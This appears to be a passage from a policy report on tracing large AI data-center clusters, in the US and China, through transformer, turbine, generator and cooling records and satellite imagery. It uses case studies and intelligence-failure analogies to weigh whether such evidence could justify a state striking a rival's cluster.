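| Transformers | Step grid power down to a voltage the site can use | Mostly 1–3 years; up to 4 for the largest | Tenders, utility filings, customs entries | Size and timing; location if the record names a substation |
| Gas turbines | Generate power on site | Deliveries into 2031 at the largest maker | Air permits, manufacturers' order books, customs entries | Size; location and timing if there is a permit |
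| Backup generators | Supply power when the main source fails | Probably 18–36 months | Air permits, tenders, customs entries | Existence, location and rough size |
| Liquid cooling | Carries heat from the chips to the outside air | Varies; suppliers usually report backlogs in dollars | Building and water permits, tenders, company filings | Size, and whether the site is built for AI chips |

None of this equipment shows who uses the cluster or for what.

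### Transformers

Power reaches a large data center at high voltage because long lines lose less energy that way. Transformers in a nearby substation lower the voltage, and smaller ones beside the buildings lower it again.

Estimates of the wait for a transformer vary. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* (Marshall, 2026) reports an April 2026 estimate by the research firm Wood Mackenzie of 18 to 36 months for data centers' electrical supplies. PwC analysts cited by pv magazine USA (2026) say high-capacity units can take up to four years. In a Wood Mackenzie survey from the second quarter of 2025, reported by Power Magazine, power transformers took 128 weeks on average, and generator step-up units, which raise a power plant's output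 to the voltage of the transmission grid, took 144.

A transformer order could therefore be the earliest physical sign of a large cluster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the biggest American sites took, or were expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt of power after construction started. Because transformers take two and a half years to arrive, some developers must order them before clearing any land, and so before satellites could photograph the clearing.

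An order is a private contract, so outsiders have to rely on utility filings, public tenders or customs entries. Customs entries should be plentiful in the United States, where imports were expected to supply 80 percent of large high-voltage transformers in 2025, according to *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* (Behr, 2025). But the importer is often a utility with thousands of customers, and a new transformer may be for any of them.

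A transformer's rating limits the power that can pass through it, and most sites stay well below that limit. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, found that very large data centers used on average 75 percent of the grid capacity they had secured, and smaller shared ones 57 percent. An analyst who treated the rating as the load would overestimate the power used by both kinds of site.

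### Gas turbines

Some developers generate their own power by burning natural gas, usually because the grid can't connect them soon enough. A few large manufacturers make most of the turbines, and they publish their order books because they are listed companies. Jaffe (2026) reported in August that GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts, Siemens Energy 69 and Mitsubishi 35. GE Vernova (2026) reported 122 gigawatts under contract at the end of September and expected at least 130 by the end of the year.

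The company planned to produce 20 gigawatts a year by late 2026, 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). The backlog would take about six years to clear at 20 gigawatts a year. It would take nearly five if output grows as planned, which fits Jaffe's report of deliveries in 2031.

These totals don't help locate a particular cluster. Of the 116 gigawatts, 63 were slot reservations, which hold a place in the production queue, and the rest were firm orders. Most turbines go to ordinary power plants. American buyers ordered roughly 54 gigawatts in 2025, and only about a tenth of that was known to be for powering data centers directly.

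Turbine capacity also overstates the load. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* calculates that a developer relying on onsite gas has to install 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data center needs, because some turbines will be out of service at any time. A site with 1,000 megawatts of turbines and no grid connection would therefore support a load of about 590 to 770 megawatts. Many planned sites may never be built. The agency's satellite tracking showed that only about a fifth of American projects for onsite gas power had started clearing land or building.

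### Backup generators

Nearly every data center has backup generators, most of which run on diesel. Because they pollute the air, American developers normally need an air quality permit, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates the size of data centers, says the generators' total capacity is often designed to cover the site's peak demand. But it is sometimes much lower, especially at the largest AI sites, so it can be a poor guide to the size of the clusters that matter most.

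Many American permit databases are public and searchable. *The Machine That Builds the Machine*, a promotional newsletter about infrastructure, describes using AI to search Texas air permits from October 2024 to April 2026. The search narrowed 85 applicants to three data center projects. One of them, in Dickens County, had applied for 120 emergency diesel generators, which the newsletter interprets as a sign of a gigawatt-scale load. But data center generators usually supply 2 to 3 megawatts each, so 120 would cover only 240 to 360 megawatts.

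The permit does not always come before the announcement, although the newsletter claims it does. In its second example, a company announced a data center in Pecos County in October 2025, and the application followed in March 2026. The search still shows that a permit can provide a county, an applicant and a count of machines before the building is finished, though the applicant may be a newly formed company with an unfamiliar name.

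The wait for generators is less well documented than the wait for turbines. The closest figure is Wood Mackenzie's 18 to 36 months, which the American Public Power Association describes as covering "critical components" in general.

### Liquid cooling

Fans can cool ordinary servers, but a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips gives off about 130 kilowatts of heat in the space of a large refrigerator. Pumps therefore send liquid past the chips to carry the heat to outdoor equipment, such as chillers, which work like large air conditioners, or cooling towers, which evaporate water. Racks are becoming denser, and the IEA expects that by 2027 the peak power demand of a single rack could equal that of 65 households.

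Of the four kinds of equipment, liquid cooling is the most specific to AI. A factory, hospital or web-hosting company might order the same transformer or diesel generator as an AI developer, but few buyers other than AI and supercomputing centers need to remove 130 kilowatts from one rack. An order for such a system is therefore good evidence that a building will hold AI or supercomputing hardware. A building without one could still hold AI chips, since eight-chip H100 servers can run on air cooling.

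Indoor equipment leaves few public records beyond tenders and company accounts, but outdoor equipment is easier to study because satellites can photograph it and some permits state its capacity.

### From chips to megawatts

Epoch AI uses a few simple formulas to convert between chips, cooling equipment and power. If the number of chips is known, the calculation starts there:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

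IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment draws. Server power per chip includes each chip's share of the processors, memory and networking in its server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. A second formula adds the cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply:

total power = IT power × peak PUE

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a facility's total power divided by its IT power. It is usually an average over a period, such as the 1.09 that Google reported for its data centers in 2025. Peak PUE instead divides the facility's maximum power capacity by its maximum IT capacity, and is higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information.

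Suppose a company installs 100,000 chips in 72-chip racks that each draw 132 kilowatts:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 100,000 ÷ 72 | 1,389 |
| Server power | 1,389 × 132 kilowatts | 183 megawatts |
| IT power | 183 × 1.14 | 209 megawatts |
| Total power, peak PUE of 1.2 | 209 × 1.2 | 251 megawatts |
| Total power, peak PUE of 1.4 | 209 × 1.4 | 293 megawatts |

The 132-kilowatt figure is consistent with Epoch AI's other figures. Nvidia rates the chips in its GB200 racks at up to 1,200 watts each, and Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and the IT overhead. That gives 2.09 kilowatts per chip, or 209 megawatts for 100,000 chips. The two calculations aren't independent, since both are based on the same Nvidia design.

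At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, this cluster would cost about $8 billion, including $5.4 billion for servers and networking. That is more than twice what Company-1 spent in the Super Micro case.

Estimating chips from power is less certain because the same electricity can run different hardware. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so each H100 needs around 1.45 kilowatts of IT power, including the 1.14 overhead. The rule of thumb of 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100s is lower and best kept for rough comparisons. The 209 megawatts could therefore run about 144,000 H100s. The 100,000 newer chips in the example provide about 250,000 H100e, 1.7 times the computing power of those H100s from the same supply.

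Epoch AI usually fills this gap by looking at which chips the owner was acquiring one quarter earlier. This works for Google or Microsoft, whose purchases analysts can estimate, but it would work much less well for a Chinese company that mixes Huawei Ascend chips with smuggled Nvidia chips and doesn't say how many it has of either.

When the number of chips is unknown, the outdoor cooling equipment provides another way in:

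IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch AI uses the specifications of hundreds of products to estimate each cooling unit's capacity from visible features, such as the number and diameter of its fans. It divides this capacity by a cooling overhead because the equipment also removes heat from lights and power supplies.

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Its model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document listed a capacity of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry's standard conversion is about 4.4 kilowatts of heat removed for every three gallons per minute, which puts the listed capacity at 212 megawatts, within 1 percent of the estimate.

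The match is close, but it only confirms the capacity of the cooling towers. Google could have installed fewer servers than the towers can cool.

Omaha is one of only two sites where Epoch AI could check its estimate against the true cooling capacity, and both estimates were nearly perfect. At other sites, it could compare the model's results with a different estimate, such as one based on a chip count, and they were between 77 and 118 percent of that value. However, Epoch AI adjusted the model using some of the same reference data, so its errors at unfamiliar sites are probably larger. Epoch AI says that, overall, 80 percent of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true IT power. For the 209-megawatt cluster, that is a range of about 150 to 290 megawatts, and one estimate in five would be further off.

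The largest known error came from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The units were actually air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat. Epoch AI caught the mistake because the estimate was far too high for a building of that size, but an error of 50 percent would have been easier to miss.

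Using several kinds of evidence reduces the risk. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which is better documented than most, Epoch AI had six sources on power capacity, including company reports and its own models. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

The cooling method does not work for some buildings. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, but a single data center can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as racks get hotter.

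Epoch AI's database of sites covered about 15 percent of global AI computing power at its launch in November 2025 and an estimated 46 percent by December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are in the United States, where permits are easiest to get.

### xAI's turbines near Memphis

xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, was never a secret. The local chamber of commerce announced it in June 2024, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has posted about it several times. The power equipment was useful for checking how big the site was and when it was running.

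The grid couldn't supply enough power at first, so xAI began bringing in gas turbines on trailers that summer. The county treated them as temporary and not yet in need of a permit. In the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines, with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts by its count. The mayor of Memphis had said that only 15 were in use, but thermal images showed 33 giving off heat. In July 2025, the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines totaling 247 megawatts.

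The permit came about a year after the first turbines and covered roughly 40 percent less capacity than the photographs had shown. An analyst who relied on it would have dated the site too late and underestimated its onsite power. The photographs fit better with xAI's statement that it had about 200,000 chips in Memphis by then. If most were H100s, they would have needed roughly 400 megawatts at peak, including cooling. The turbines and a 150-megawatt grid connection could have supplied that with a normal margin.

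According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, SpaceX owns Colossus 2, the largest data center in the world. Many of its turbines are across the Tennessee state line in Southaven, Mississippi, so a search of only Tennessee's permits would have missed them. An xAI affiliate with a different name applied for a permit there for 41 turbines totaling about 1,200 megawatts. By the International Energy Agency's ratio, those turbines could support 700 to 920 megawatts. That is a little below the gigawatt of total power that Epoch AI had forecast for February 2026, but the site also uses other power sources.

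xAI planned to build Colossus 2 in 12 months, which would be impossible for a developer who had to wait five years for a new turbine. Rented, secondhand and previously reserved machines can all arrive much sooner. A long queue at the factory therefore doesn't guarantee years of warning.

### Orders without an address

Equipment orders are an early sign of a cluster because the waits are long, but long waits also lead buyers to order before they know where the equipment will go. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* describes developers and utilities having to secure production slots increasingly far ahead. A company that reserves a turbine for 2031 may not have chosen a site, and could still sell its slot or cancel the project. The reservation shows that someone expects to need the power, but not where a cluster will be.

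Large cloud companies buy standard equipment in bulk and assign it to sites later, which makes orders even harder to link to a particular site. An order for 300 pad-mounted transformers, the box-shaped kind that stand beside buildings, could be for one campus or for ten. Wood Mackenzie expects the biggest data center operators in the United States to need 9,395 of these transformers in 2030, up from 1,573 in 2025.

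Most heavy electrical equipment is unrelated to AI. Demand for generator step-up transformers rose by 274 percent between 2019 and 2025, mainly because every new wind or solar farm needs one. In 2020, data centers accounted for less than 2 percent of the American market for electrical equipment. Wood Mackenzie thinks their share could reach 40 percent by 2030, so a large American order is becoming much more likely to be for a data center. But having more data center orders may also make it harder to identify any one site.

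Developers plan far more data centers than they will build. In the United States, they are still seeking power for projects totaling about 600 gigawatts, while they have signed construction or supply agreements with utilities for 183 gigawatts. An equipment order is better evidence than a request for power because the buyer has committed money, but it doesn't establish when the data center will be finished. Manufacturers have demanded 20 percent more from customers with year-old orders to keep to the delivery schedule. Construction can also stop, as it did on the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025.

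### Equipment made in China

China makes most of its own transformers and cooling equipment, so a Chinese data center can be built without leaving a customs record for either. Gas turbines matter less there because nearly all developers of onsite gas power for data centers are in the United States. Some diesel generators do leave customs records, since Chinese data centers have long favored foreign engine brands, some of them imported, although domestic makers such as Weichai and Yuchai have been gaining market share. A jump in imports of very large diesel engines could be a sign that China is building more data centers, but hospitals, mines and ships also use such engines.

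China's two main grid companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, are state-owned and buy transformers in large batches through public tenders. The tenders typically list each unit's voltage, rating and grid project, and the award notices name the supplier. An analyst could use them to spot a new substation in a district known for data centers. But that substation may serve the whole district, and a private company that builds a substation on its own land can buy the transformers without a public tender.

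The state telecoms companies also publish tenders for generators and cooling systems. Tenders for national purchases mostly list totals, while those from a provincial branch buying for one project are more likely to name the data center. Like the server tenders, they contain little information about internet companies.

Publicly listed cooling suppliers, such as Envicool in Shenzhen, report their revenue by product line and the share that comes from their five largest customers. They can usually leave out the customers' names and don't normally list the sites where they installed equipment. A sharp rise in liquid cooling sales is decent evidence that Chinese companies are installing more high-density AI racks, but only if the rise is in domestic sales, since suppliers also export.

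Installed equipment is also harder to study in China. Epoch AI notes that substations there are often inside rectangular buildings, while American ones are usually outdoors, and that Chinese permits are harder to find. Outdoor cooling equipment may still be visible, as the cooling towers were at Huawei's site in Horinger.

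## Combining the records to identify a site

An analyst usually has to combine several records to find a cluster. A procurement clue, such as a tender or a news report about an order, narrows the search to a company and a city or county. Satellite images show whether that area has a building with the right equipment, and official filings help to date the building.

Epoch AI found some of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi in this way. Its researchers had read that Amazon had sites in Madison County, so they looked through satellite images of the county until they saw a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

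Analysts have to start with a clue from the records because satellite images cover too much ground to search without one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the images as poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch and much better for following construction at a known site. A data hall can look like a warehouse from above, so an analyst has to check whether the building has cooling units and generators around it or only loading bays.

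Images can also correct what companies publish. Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman data center were complete. An image from April 3 shows that the builders hadn't finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its schedule also slipped. In October 2024 it had promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and six months later it expected to finish only the first phase by December 2026.

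### Huawei's campus at Horinger

The most detailed published example from China is Cottier and Bye's November 2026 study of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Builders began clearing land there in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and Huawei has published documents about the campus's servers, so the researchers already knew where to look. They bought high-resolution satellite images to work out how much computing power the campus had.

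The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the North zone have few or no cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that these buildings probably don't hold powerful AI chips and left them out. That left four buildings with dense cooling equipment, two in the West zone and two in the South.

They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image seems to show water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the tower fans have colored "ghosts", which appear when the blades move between the moments at which the satellite records each color. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in its public directory, gives the dates:

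| Date | Evidence | AI buildings running | IT power | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 11, 2025 | Fans turning at Building 1 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| May 12, 2026 | Fans turning and cars parked at Building 4 | 2 | 87 MW | 41,000 H100e |
| August 18, 2026 | Fans turning at Building 5 | 3 | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e |
| About September 23, 2026 | Local government announces a completion filing for Building 2 | 3 | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e |
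| December 22, 2026 (forecast) | Three months allowed for installing servers in Building 2 | 4 | 216 MW | 104,000 H100e |

The first three dates are when the images were taken, and each building may have started operating earlier. Building 4, for example, was still under a crane on March 5, 2026, so it probably reached full operation during the following ten weeks. The September filing gives a more exact date, but that date is for the building's completion. The three months for installing servers are Epoch AI's assumption.

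The power figures also depend on an assumed rack occupancy, the share of server racks in use. Cottier and Bye estimate from the cooling equipment that the four buildings could support 286 megawatts of IT power, but the directory expects only 216 megawatts when all four are running, because Epoch AI multiplies capacity by an occupancy rate of about 76 percent. That rate is for the whole Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus, and Huawei's own rate could be quite different. The estimate of 81,000 H100e for the three running buildings would rise to about 107,000 if their racks were full and fall to about 53,000 if they were half full.

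No image shows which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed a four-month gap between sale and installation. They estimated that the campus holds about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. As a check, they calculated that the campus would have used 11 percent of all 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026, which is believable for Huawei's flagship site. This check can rule out an absurd answer, but it isn't independent, because it uses the same sales estimates.

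Ascend chips are a safe guess for Huawei's own campus. At another company's site, the guess would greatly affect the estimate of computing power, because the same 170 megawatts could run Blackwell chips equivalent to about 200,000 H100s.

| Claim about Horinger | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, cooling units and moving fans | Satellite images | Observed |
| Building 2 complete by about September 23 | Local government announcement | Documented |
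| 170 MW of IT power in August | Cooling model and the zone's occupancy rate | Inferred |
| 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs | Huawei's estimated sales and a four-month lag | Inferred |
| 81,000 H100e | Chip estimate and rated performance | Inferred |
| Users and workload | Servers designed for both training and inference | Unknown |

Together, these uncertainties give a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e for Horinger. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the central estimate, far above even the top of that range, so the study's main conclusion about the gap between the two sites is well supported. It is much less clear whether Horinger is the largest cluster in China.

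The researchers found and measured the campus without customs records, which don't exist for chips made in China. The only procurement data they used was a national total, the estimate of Huawei's sales.

The workload is still unknown. Huawei's documents describe servers built for training large models and for inference (running finished models to answer queries), and Cottier and Bye think the campus probably has many kinds of users. Its size doesn't show whether it is used for training or inference. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes plans for a data center with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, which DeepSeek reportedly wants for inference. At about 0.5 H100e each, they would provide about 80,000 H100e, almost exactly as much as Horinger.

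### How much each clue adds

A calculation with invented numbers shows how clues combine. Suppose an analyst has a list of 100 candidate sites, and 5 of them hold a frontier cluster, one big enough to train the leading models. A clue, perhaps a large order for liquid cooling, appears at 60 percent of the sites with a frontier cluster and 10 percent of the others, so it is six times as likely to appear at a site with such a cluster.

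| Sites still on the list | With a frontier cluster | Without one | Chance that a given site has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Those with the first clue | 3 | 9.5 | 24% |
| Those with a second, independent clue too | 1.8 | 0.95 | 65% |

(The fractions are averages over many such searches.)

If an analyst selects sites using one fairly strong clue, three in four will not be large AI clusters. Requiring a second clue of the same strength makes each remaining site more likely than not to be a cluster, and requiring a third would raise the chance to 92 percent. But each requirement also removes real clusters from the list, and after two clues, it has lost more than three of the five that the analyst wanted to find.

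The length of the starting list matters as much as the clues. If the same 5 clusters were among 1,000 candidates, two independent clues would raise a candidate's chance of being one of them to only 15 percent. A record that names a district can therefore be worth more than another sign of heavy cooling, because it shortens the list.

The 65 percent figure also depends on the second clue being independent of the first. If the second clue is a news article that repeats the order the analyst already knew about, the article will exist for every site with an order, whether or not the site has a cluster. So it rules out no sites, and the chance stays at 24 percent. An analyst who mistakes the article for new evidence will report 65 percent. Many real clues are partly independent. If, among sites with the first clue, the second is only twice as likely at those with a cluster as at those without,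 the chance rises to 39 percent.

News reports about chips often repeat one another. Most of the many articles about 115,000 Nvidia chips for Xinjiang and Qinghai rely on Bloomberg's reading of one set of documents, so together they count as roughly one piece of evidence.

A satellite image can also appear to corroborate a source without adding independent evidence. Before the Iraq war of 2003, a defector codenamed Curveball told interrogators that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants, and described where the plants were kept. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that analysts located the sites in satellite images and took the suitable buildings there as corroboration, although they saw no sign of the plants themselves. Curveball had invented the plants, but someone who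 knows a site can describe its buildings accurately and still lie about what is in them. Similarly, if an informant says that a building holds 50,000 smuggled chips, an image of the building mainly confirms that the informant knows the area.

### The aluminum tubes

Analysts can misread an accurate procurement record, as they did with Iraq's aluminum tubes. In 2001, American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a high-strength alloy, 81 millimeters across and 900 long. Foreign authorities seized a shipment of about 2,000, so the analysts had samples. The CIA decided that the tubes were probably for gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Most other agencies came to agree, and in October 2002 they presented the tubes as compelling evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program.

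They were wrong. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report to the president, reports that postwar investigators found no attempt to restart the program after 1991. The best explanation for the tubes was that Iraq wanted them for 81-millimeter rockets.

The Energy Department had found that explanation by May 2001. Iraq already made rockets from tubes of the same alloy, diameter and wall thickness, and had 160,000 of them in 1989. A country with such a rocket program would probably order more tubes whether or not it was building centrifuges, so the order was very weak evidence of a nuclear program. In terms of the calculation above, the order was perhaps no more likely with a centrifuge program than without one. The CIA had concentrated on whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge, which they could, though not well.

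The CIA then passed up chances to correct itself. In early September 2002, one of its officers suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency declined because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. Later that month, it gave outside contractors a stack of its own data, and they produced a paper supporting its view within a day, without consulting the Energy Department. Between July 2001 and July 2002, the CIA had also written at least nine more assessments of the tubes. None contained new support for its view, but a reader who received all of them could easily have thought the evidence was growing.

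Analysts also interpreted smaller facts to fit their theory. They considered the price of up to $17.50 per tube suspiciously high, although an American manufacturer had quoted the Energy Department $19.27. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the analysts called this a cover story, which, as the WMD Commission points out, made their theory almost impossible to disprove. Their suspicion was reasonable at first, because Iraq had successfully deceived inspectors before 1991, but they came to use it as a reason to ignore contrary evidence.

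Even the Energy Department, which had correctly rejected one clue, still wrongly believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It relied on other evidence that was no better, including reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, which were based on documents that turned out to be forged.

An analyst looking for Chinese clusters could repeat these mistakes with a transformer order or a large, well-guarded building, since both have many ordinary explanations. And someone who is sure that China has a secret cluster can treat every failure to find it as proof that China has hidden it well.

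### The BBC China

Two years after the tubes were seized, American and British intelligence correctly traced a nuclear shipment. A factory in Malaysia had made centrifuge parts for the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist. In October 2003, a German-owned cargo ship, the BBC China, was carrying the parts from Dubai to Libya. President George W. Bush said in a February 2004 speech that the ship's manifest listed the containers as full of "used machine parts". German and Italian authorities diverted the ship to Italy. In December 2003, Libya announced it was giving up its nuclear weapons program.

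Officials seized the goods in both cases, so the seizure doesn't explain the difference. The main reason seems to be that spies had penetrated Khan's network. They could learn from the sellers what the factory was making and who had ordered it, whereas the CIA had to guess the purpose of Iraq's tubes from their shape. Khan's parts were also made to a centrifuge design, and no ordinary use explained them equally well. The intelligence agencies had also made a specific prediction about the cargo of a particular ship, which anyone could have tested by opening the containers.

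The closest equivalent for chips is the Super Micro case, in which American investigators have messages about where in China to deliver servers. Information from inside a sale is probably more useful than several outside clues, because it connects the goods to a buyer.

AI chips differ from centrifuge parts in other ways. Nobody is likely to mistake an H100 for a rocket part, so the hardware is less ambiguous than the tubes were, but it is uncertain what the chips are used for after delivery. Libya depended on foreign suppliers for its centrifuges, while Huawei can fill a campus with chips made in China, so there is no ship for a foreign government to stop. Centrifuge parts are also rare enough that one shipment stands out, whereas companies legally buy millions of AI chips a year.

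Checking the answer is also much harder. Italian officials could open a container in port, but no foreign inspector can walk into Horinger and count the racks. The shipment on the BBC China showed what Libya was buying, but it did not lead investigators straight to a hidden building. Libya then let American, British and international inspectors see its nuclear sites.

### What the best open database leaves out

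Epoch AI runs the best open database of AI data centers, which covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing power on December 3, 2026. The other 54 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 21 to 70 percent, is at sites not in the database.

The world had roughly 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, judging by Epoch AI's smuggling figures. Even if the total hadn't grown since, 54 percent of it would be about 12 million H100e, nearly 150 times the estimate for Horinger.

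Most of the computing power missing from Epoch AI's list probably isn't secret. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It warns that data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount. Horinger was below that size until the summer of 2026, although Epoch AI accepts smaller sites outside the United States. Epoch AI also finds sites largely through company announcements, news and social media posts, so a developer who avoids publicity is more likely to stay off the list.

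Coverage has roughly tripled since the database opened, but many of the clusters it has added already existed, so the growth in known sites doesn't measure how fast clusters are being built. The Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report* describes a similar mistake by American intelligence, in which an apparent increase in Iraq's chemical weapons activity came from more frequent surveillance flights taking more pictures of the same thing.

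Coverage of China is harder to judge. After a broad search of the country's main data center hubs, Cottier and Bye found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one in Wuhu and one in Ulanqab. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts the Ulanqab site at 123,000 H100e, about 50% more than Horinger. Together, Horinger and Ulanqab have about 204,000 H100e, which is about a tenth of the roughly 2 million that China had at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips, and a smaller share of what it has now. The directory lists ByteDance only as "possibly" the owner and user of the chips at Ulanqab.

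## Whether this evidence could support a decision to strike

Analysts can now point to two of China's largest clusters, estimate their computing power and suggest a likely owner. A government deciding whether to destroy one would need to know much more. The argument that a state could find and attack a rival's frontier cluster in time has five premises:

1. Building the cluster takes chips and equipment that leave records when somebody buys or moves them.
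2. The attacker obtains and understands those records before the cluster has done what the attacker fears.
3. The records lead to one site.
4. The attacker can tie that site to frontier training.
5. The attacker is certain enough to justify using force.

The argument holds only if all five are true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about 33 percent.

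### Testing the premises

The easiest claim to defend is that the inputs are traceable. American chips leave plenty of records outside China, but Chinese-made chips and equipment leave hardly any, so foreign records cover less of China's supply each year. However, data centers are harder to hide than purchases. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* points out that gigawatt-scale sites can involve thousands of construction workers from many organizations, and that satellites can see their cooling equipment. OpenAI's site in Abilene had about 3,000 workers in July 2025. Epoch AI considers the common comparison with the Manhattan Project misleading because a project of this size would be much harder to keep secret. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that such data centers are too large and too hot to put underground easily.

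Whether the evidence arrives in time depends partly on how fast the rival builds. The developer at Abilene planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts within two years of starting construction, while xAI reportedly built its first Memphis cluster in 122 days. An intelligence agency that watched transformer orders might have years of warning about a project like Abilene. Researchers who rely on customs declarations would probably learn of either project only after it opened.

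The attacker could still strike after the cluster opens, as long as it acts before the cluster produces something decisive. Estimates of how long that would take vary widely. Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without humans. They say that, by most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks it could take days to weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond.

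Analysts can usually narrow the search to a single site if the data center is large and nobody is hiding it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if the owner is trying to hide them, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much, so a state might be able to power such a cluster without using the grid.

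A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e would have less than a tenth of the computing power of Colossus 2. This premise is therefore fairly safe if only the very largest clusters are dangerous, but much weaker if a cluster the size of Horinger is dangerous too. Analysts can also pick the wrong building, because a utility would see the same steady demand from a cryptocurrency mine as from an AI cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines, some of which can use up to 500 megawatts.

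The weakest premise is that the attacker can tie the site to frontier training. Procurement records cover equipment, but Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is an activity, intelligence recursion, which could begin without any new equipment orders in a data center that analysts had watched for years. Even in the United States, where records are best, Epoch AI often doesn't know for sure who is using a finished data center.

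In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud service. They could also miss a real advance. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, and its developers partly credited better algorithms, which tracking hardware shipments can't detect.

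An attacker would mostly have to rely on spies, intercepted communications or people inside the project to learn how a cluster is used. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is feasible because security at most AI labs is "remarkably lax". Arnold agrees about Western labs but expects Chinese ones to be much harder to penetrate, which is a particular problem for the United States. Procurement records could still help check an informant's account, for example by showing whether a company could plausibly own as many chips as the informant claims.

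The attacker can't be more confident in the whole case for a strike than in its judgment of how the cluster is used. Confidence can also be misplaced, as it was with Iraq's aluminum tubes. Even if 92 percent confidence in each target were justified, the attacker would hit the wrong building about one time in twelve.

### A threat needs less evidence than an attack

Supporters of AI deterrence can reply that a threat may work without good evidence, because a government might hold back a dangerous project if it can't be sure that its data centers have gone unnoticed. Hendrycks and Khoja consider ambiguity useful. For example, American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to test how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to premature attacks, but they blame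 this risk on the race to superintelligence and expect it with or without a policy of deterrence.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think the comparison with nuclear weapons breaks down. A state can see missiles coming, but a rival could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which clearly calls for an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* similarly calls the proposed red lines "unclear and unmonitorable". (MAIM, or Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is the name that Hendrycks and colleagues gave to their deterrence scheme.)

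Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a strike would achieve much, since the owner can rebuild a data center or move the training elsewhere. If they are right, the five premises aren't enough to support a decision to strike, because the attacker would also have to find the other sites that could take over the training. Published research has located less than half of the world's AI computing power.

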